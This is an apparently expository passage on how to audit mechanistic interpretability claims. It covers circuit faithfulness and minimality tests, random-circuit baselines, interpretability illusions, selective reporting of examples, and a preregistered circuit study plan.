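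An auditor can avoid the problem by allowing three verdicts. With 1,000 reference changes and 50 edges, an edge that beats fewer than about 870 of the changes is superfluous, one that beats more than about 930 is necessary, and anything in between is undecided. A claim of minimality requires every edge to be necessary. The main text and the appendix may give different accounts of the docstring circuit because the main text passed undecided edges and the appendix failed them.

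### Better than random circuits

Researchers also compare whole circuits with random ones. Shi and colleagues built 100 circuits of each size from random paths. Under their 90% threshold, a circuit passes only if it is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat even random circuits with 90%.

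A random circuit that contains most of the model can still fail because it lacks one important edge, so beating it is less remarkable than it sounds. If each edge has an independent 90% chance of being included, the chance that a random circuit includes all of a particular 50 edges is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The comparison shows that the published edges are not an arbitrary selection, but not that all of them are needed. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed it despite their superfluous edges.

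Comparing the damage from removal is less reliable. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more harm than removing random edges from the rest of the model. But for the IOI and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from a corrupted sentence. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

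Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. For each of four models, they ranked the edges and kept the smallest number tested that reached 85% faithfulness. The circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than for circuits of randomly sampled edges, which scored near zero. Random edges are a weak baseline because they may not form a path from input to output. Each circuit is also the smallest only under one ranking of the edges, so a different selection might reach 85% with fewer.

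Random sets of components sometimes perform as well as a proposed circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Its six-head circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well. The paper therefore claims that the circuit is better than typical sets of its size, but not uniquely good.

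Even this comparison doesn't correct for searching over many sets. If 4% of random sets match the circuit, the best of 25 random sets has a 64% chance of matching it. The paper's other argument for the circuit is that its heads have a clear interpretation, which random sets generally lack. An auditor could check this by trying equally hard to interpret the eight random sets that performed as well as the circuit.

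### Repeating the whole search

A fairer comparison repeats the search on data with nothing to find. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the symbols B and C. They measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. A greedy search then selected up to 12 of the model's 384 attention heads to account for the change. Ablating these heads removed 66% to 92% of the change, depending on symbol order, while ablating random sets of heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

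The random sets had not been through a search, so Li and colleagues also built a null distribution that included the search. They took pairs of prompts with few and many Bs, randomly swapped the labels within pairs, and repeated the selection from the start. The real result was more extreme than all 99 trials, giving p = 1/100, the smallest value 99 trials can produce. They could do this for only one of the four symbol orders, because the other three always gave the same two prompts.

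This rules out the possibility that the search merely fitted noise. But swapping the labels removes the effect of the count, so the null cannot show whether different heads would have explained the real effect just as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a compact set is neither unique nor necessarily the smallest.

The same idea works for other claims about a model's internals. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) fits directions in a model's activations that are meant to represent which answer option a prompt cued. As a control, it then shuffles the option labels, fits new directions and intervenes with them in the same way. Any effect of these new directions must come from the procedure. A second control uses random directions with the same covariance as the real activations, to test whether any typical direction would change the answer.

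Researchers can also randomise the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper proposes running the whole interpretability method on B randomised versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

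The randomised networks may have entirely random weights, one reinitialised block or only part of the usual training. According to the paper, including networks with fully random weights rules out artefacts of this kind.

An explanation that fits a random network as well as it fits the real model is worthless. But passing this test guarantees less than it seems to, because a random network usually can't do the task, and a good circuit score may simply reflect the fact that the real model can. Partly trained networks provide a harder test. An auditor also needs a suitable score, since faithfulness measured as a fraction of the model's own performance becomes meaningless when that performance is near zero.

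### What else does the circuit affect?

A circuit can matter for its task because it matters for nearly everything the model does, as seemed true of Li and Subramani's circuits of attention heads and MLPs.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes four "unit tests" for such cases, named after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. Suppose a circuit is said to recognise praise in film reviews:

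- It should still work when the review is reworded without changing the opinion.
- It should not respond to "The film was not great" as praise, although the sentence contains a word of praise.
- Disabling it should not harm the model's grammar or arithmetic.
- It should do better than an equally large set of components chosen by some cheap rule.

The paper also plots the effect on the target behaviour against the damage elsewhere at different intervention strengths. This prevents researchers from choosing only the strength at which a circuit looks most specific. In a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, looking only at the target behaviour missed failures involving particular words and negation. A pilot can show that such failures occur, but not how common they are in published circuits.

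Gao and Gao used a good negative control in their study of how models learn labels from examples in a prompt. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label, the margin for the right answer fell by 2.87. When they instead replaced it with a different sentence of the same class and length, as a control, the margin moved by only 0.08. The model's answer therefore depended on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its other content.

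It can be harder to tell what a set of heads is specific to. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only strings of symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. They ablated these heads while the model read sixteen short reports and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports themselves. The heads might weigh evidence or just help the model write "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

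Their results also suggest that the answer words matter. They kept sets of heads fixed and tried 256 pairs of answer words with each of the four symbol orders. In only 6% of the 1,024 combinations did the sets meet the original standards for both removing and restoring the effect. The sets may still have had weaker effects in the other combinations.

Punzo and colleagues found that their circuits transferred unevenly to related tests of animacy, so they don't claim to have found a universal circuit for it. A claim limited to the kind of sentence they tested would be easier to defend.

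### When there is no short list

Minimality is a natural goal if a few components produce most of the effect, but sometimes many components each contribute a little. In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty "writer" heads store the class of each example sentence at its label, and about ninety "reader" heads later retrieve the labels that match the new sentence. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Removing six named writers did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers, so a diagram naming those six would not identify a special group.

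The readers are similar. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit, so an answer that is ahead by 1.3 needs at least seven of them, and amplifying a few could not replace the rest. If ninety heads contributed equally, each would supply about 1.1% of the total, so a threshold of 1% would keep them all and one of 1.2% would discard them all. Gao and Gao instead describe such a population by the direction it reads or writes, and check that this direction matters more than a random subspace of the same dimension. An auditor should test that claim about the direction and not expect a minimal list of heads.

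Another approach is to train models in which short lists are more likely to exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability it had in the full model. For 14 of 15 more prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to meet the same standard. The median was 12.

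At most 40 of the roughly 41,000 neurons are active at any token, and removing an inactive neuron normally changes nothing, so a 12-neuron circuit is less compact than it looks beside the total. Each circuit explains one prediction, not a task. Without the 11 neurons, the model still gave "eat" about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can also produce the word. The search added neurons until the circuit was good enough, so the smallest number required is 11 or fewer.

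Korznikov and colleagues make activations sparse to obtain compact circuits. They contrast this with the method of Leo Gao and colleagues, who in 2025 made the weights sparse for the same purpose. With either method, a small circuit shows that a model trained this way can be explained compactly, but not that an ordinary model performing the same task contains a circuit as small.

### Proving minimality

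For small networks, Hadad and colleagues can replace these statistical comparisons with proofs. Removing components one at a time normally guarantees only that no single component is superfluous. They prove that this procedure also rules out superfluous groups of components if the standard of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

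Ordinary measures often lack this property. In the IOI circuit, some heads make the right answer less likely, and Shi and colleagues found that faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges. Li and colleagues found that between 17% and 31% of the additions they checked worsened their score. Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a circuit to agree with the model for every input in a continuous range, whatever values the components outside the circuit take within a range at least as wide. Under suitable conditions, adding a component can't break such a circuit, because the circuit already worked for any value the component might have.

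They can also calculate a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Suppose every faithful circuit must include component A and at least one of B and C. It then needs at least two components, so if a search finds a faithful circuit with exactly two, no smaller one exists. In some of their experiments, the ordinary search reached this limit, which proves that those circuits were as small as possible.

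The proofs take much longer than ordinary tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, finding a circuit by checking sample inputs took about a quarter of a second, but fewer than half of the resulting circuits stayed faithful throughout a small neighbourhood of those inputs. A method that guarantees this took about 50 minutes per circuit. The guaranteed circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

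## How were the examples and hypotheses in an interpretability study chosen?

A circuit can pass tests of faithfulness and minimality even if it is one of a few clean cases among hundreds that researchers tried. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, newer tools divide a model into millions of features, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited, but a paper can present only a few of each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists carefully selected examples, narrow ranges of inputs and missing comparisons with simpler methods among the field's current problems.

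Hypotheses and models are selected too. Méloux and colleagues point out that earlier researchers proposed by hand a few of the vast number of algorithms that a network might be running. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers mostly release them for particular research or commercial reasons.

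A search through many components will turn up some apparent findings by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on an untrained version of BERT, an early language model. The researchers correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, though the researchers don't expect them to remain significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

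### Two older illusions and a newer one

Researchers often interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the interpretation can depend on where the texts come from, so using only one dataset can give a clear but misleading answer. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, while the Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

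Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top examples or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of top examples, which came from randomly chosen neurons, and in 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. If top examples were no more alike than random sentences, a researcher who inspected all 768 neurons in the layer would still find patterns in more than 100 of them at the 14% rate.

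The annotators also found patterns in 82% of 33 sets from random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern therefore doesn't show that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT places similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. As a result, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another, but only within one dataset.

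*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a different problem, this one with subspace patching, which does intervene on the model. Researchers copy the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction from one run into another. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the direction stores the information they were looking for.

A toy network shows how this can go wrong. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x, and the first unit has no effect. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activation from a run with input 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to store the input, although the network normally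 carries it through the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 47%, although patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, reducing the logit difference by 141% before the removal and 128% after.

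Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also doubt that the MLP direction meant much, because patching it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had preferred the logit difference because several components share the signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. Both measures are defensible, but whether there is a finding to explain depends on which one is used.

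The reply also argues that the check would reject the toy network's third unit, which keeps only 20% of its effect. But this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than unit length, although both papers define patching with unit vectors. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to unit length to strengthen their objection, but by the patching formula, the third unit and the misleading direction then both keep their whole effect, because the network has only one output. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in the toy network, but this doesn't show whether it works in GPT-2.

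Both illusions concern old models, but automated labelling has a similar weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example from Apertus-8B, a newer language model. Five draws of example texts for the same feature produced five labels, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". Their scores on one measure ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. On a second measure, the label that had scored highest came last, and the one that had scored lowest tied for first. A researcher who could redraw the examples and choose the measure could make this feature look well understood or not understood at all. This is a single feature chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

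An auditor can seldom detect such choices from the finished explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of the form "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". It finds that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even when the auditor has good access to the procedure. The paper therefore recommends restricting the choices in advance.

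### How many cases did the researchers try?

Some researchers disclose how often their method works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that led to one output on one prompt. They say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this share hard to quantify precisely. They describe their published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

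One example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, and the failures on other prompts don't weaken it. But one couplet can't show how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the features.

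The number of cases tried (the denominator) limits what readers can infer from the successes about the rest. Suppose a mechanism appeared in every prompt that the graphs explained. If the graphs explained a quarter of all prompts, the mechanism could be present in anywhere from 25% to 100% of all prompts.

How the cases were chosen also affects how far to trust each one. Suppose a method produces a convincing but false account for 1% of prompts. A team that tried 12 prompts and published three accounts would expect about 0.1 false accounts in total. A team that tried 300 would expect three, so all three of its published accounts could be false. Follow-up experiments reduce this danger if the researchers haven't already used them to choose the cases. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run theirs only after choosing the case studies, and that they fixed the features' labels before measuring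 the effects of altering those features.

A paper that reports a success rate needs a rule for which cases to count. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced an 18-layer model's MLPs with interpretable features. The replacement produced the same next token as the original for 50% of a random sample of prompts, which excluded those that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. Excluding the easy, high-confidence prompts probably lowered the figure, and readers can allow for this because the paper states the rule.

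### Testing the explanation on new cases

An auditor should first ask how many components, prompts, tasks and candidate explanations the researchers examined, and why they stopped. If the researchers don't know how many they examined, the auditor may be able to get minimum counts from their saved notebooks and prompt logs.

The auditor can then draw a random sample from everything the claim covers and apply the explanation without adjusting it. If the explanation works for 5 of 20 random prompts, it probably works for between 9% and 49% of all the prompts the claim covers. That range is wide, but it would rule out a claim that the explanation usually works.

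*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example from outside interpretability. A program for applying legal rules beat two Claude models by up to 41 percentage points on tasks the researchers had picked. The researchers then drew six more tasks at random from 153 and recorded the selection before reading the task descriptions. The program's lead on these tasks was only one to three points. The original results may have been accurate for the chosen tasks, but they were a poor guide to the program's lead on the others.

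An auditor can also test the explanation by giving it to a person or a language model and asking for predictions about inputs they haven't seen. For neuron 221, the auditor could show 20 pairs of sentences and ask which sentence in each pair activates it more. Someone guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Other people or models should judge the same pairs without the explanation. If they do equally well, the explanation didn't improve the predictions.

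Researchers should also keep the data they use to find an explanation separate from the data they use to test it. A random split is not always enough. If researchers divided the Quora questions in half and interpreted neuron 221 on one half, the other half would probably confirm that it responds to questions about songs, because the error appears only on a different kind of text. If they then revise the label to fit that text, they need new text for the next test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that if we claim a translation model chose a masculine word because the sentence mentioned a doctor, that interpretation should hold for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones to be useful.

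### A study that counted its failed predictions

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) fixed their predictions in advance and reported how they turned out. They trained small language models and tested whether the models chose pronouns that matched a name, for example "she" after "Sue cried because". One model trained on web text got 94% of these items right early in training and almost none later, although the relevant evidence was still in the data. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if examples of it are frequent enough in the training text.

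The researchers recorded their predictions in a version-controlled repository, froze the main document under a tag, and added later changes as dated amendments. They list 22 predictions as passed, 12 as failed and 8 as unscoreable. One of the 22 passes is a separately listed part of a larger prediction that failed, so a stricter count gives 21.

| Registered prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
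| Reversing all the evidence for the pronoun rule destroys it | All three runs lost the rule | Passed |
| Reversing 64.5% of the evidence destroys it | All three runs lost the rule, but the edit damaged unrelated abilities in two | Unscoreable |
| Adding evidence to the web text restores it | No run recovered | Failed |
| Every web-trained run ends with the rule losing to the competing pattern | One run still got 77% of items right | Failed |

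Li and Sreedhar counted a prediction as unscoreable if it failed a validity check they had set beforehand. Researchers could use such a category to hide failures, but in the 64.5% case it led Li and Sreedhar to exclude an apparent success. An auditor should check that the researchers recorded their validity checks before they had results and applied them to good and bad results alike.

Seven groups of predictions also had a falsifier, a result that Li and Sreedhar had agreed would count against the claim. The last two failures in the table each triggered one. But a falsifier can be too hard to trigger. Their theory about where the survival boundary lies made two ranking predictions, and both failed without triggering the theory's falsifier, which required an almost complete reversal of the expected pattern. Li and Sreedhar report both failures and leave the location of the boundary open.

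The researchers failed to restore the rule, and the paper reports as a main finding that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. They had planned the test but predicted the opposite result, so the asymmetry is a post hoc hypothesis. They then registered an amendment to test whether adding all the evidence before the rule collapsed would save it, and it did not.

An outsider can compare the frozen document with the paper, check every verdict and run the released scoring code. They could also repeat the training with new random seeds, since it took about 36 hours in total on one graphics processor. Li and Sreedhar have set aside 18 trained runs to test two more predictions later, and they say nobody has evaluated these runs.

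An outsider can't verify that nobody looked at those runs, or at any other results, before the predictions went into the ledger. A tag doesn't prove it, and training takes little enough compute that someone could have run a private pilot. The ledger also doesn't cover the finding that, in the surviving models, one attention head accounted for most of the preference for the right pronoun. Li and Sreedhar planned that analysis after seeing the main results and label it as exploratory.

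### What a preregistered circuit study would fix

Researchers can't register a list of heads before they have looked for one. They can explore freely on discovery data, register the circuit they find, and then test it on data they haven't used. An invented plan for a circuit of 15 heads on a task like IOI might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The 15 listed heads can do the task while the MLPs run normally, and none of the 15 is superfluous |
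| Task distribution | Sentences from 30 templates, with both name orders equally common; 20 templates for discovery and 10 for evaluation |
| Ablation method | Replace whole heads, at every token position, with their averages over 1,000 sentences that repeat no name |
| Metric | The circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's |
| Threshold | Between 85% and 115% for the circuit; a drop of at least 2% of the full model's logit difference for each head |
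| Rule for K | First remove the other heads in the same class, as listed in the plan |
| Controls | Random sets of 15 heads from the same layers; a repeat of the whole search on shuffled labels; an unrelated task |
| Refuting result | A circuit score clearly outside 85–115%, or any head whose effect is clearly below 2% |
| Unscoreable result | The full model prefers the right name in fewer than 90% of evaluation sentences |

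The plan also needs a definition of "clearly". Because there are 15 heads to test, it could use a 99.7% confidence interval for each head's effect. A head would count as superfluous if the whole interval is below 2%, necessary if the whole interval is above 2%, and undecided otherwise.

The plan should also state how many tasks and circuits the team explored before choosing this one. Someone else should write the ten evaluation templates and release them only after registration, so that the team can't test on them beforehand.
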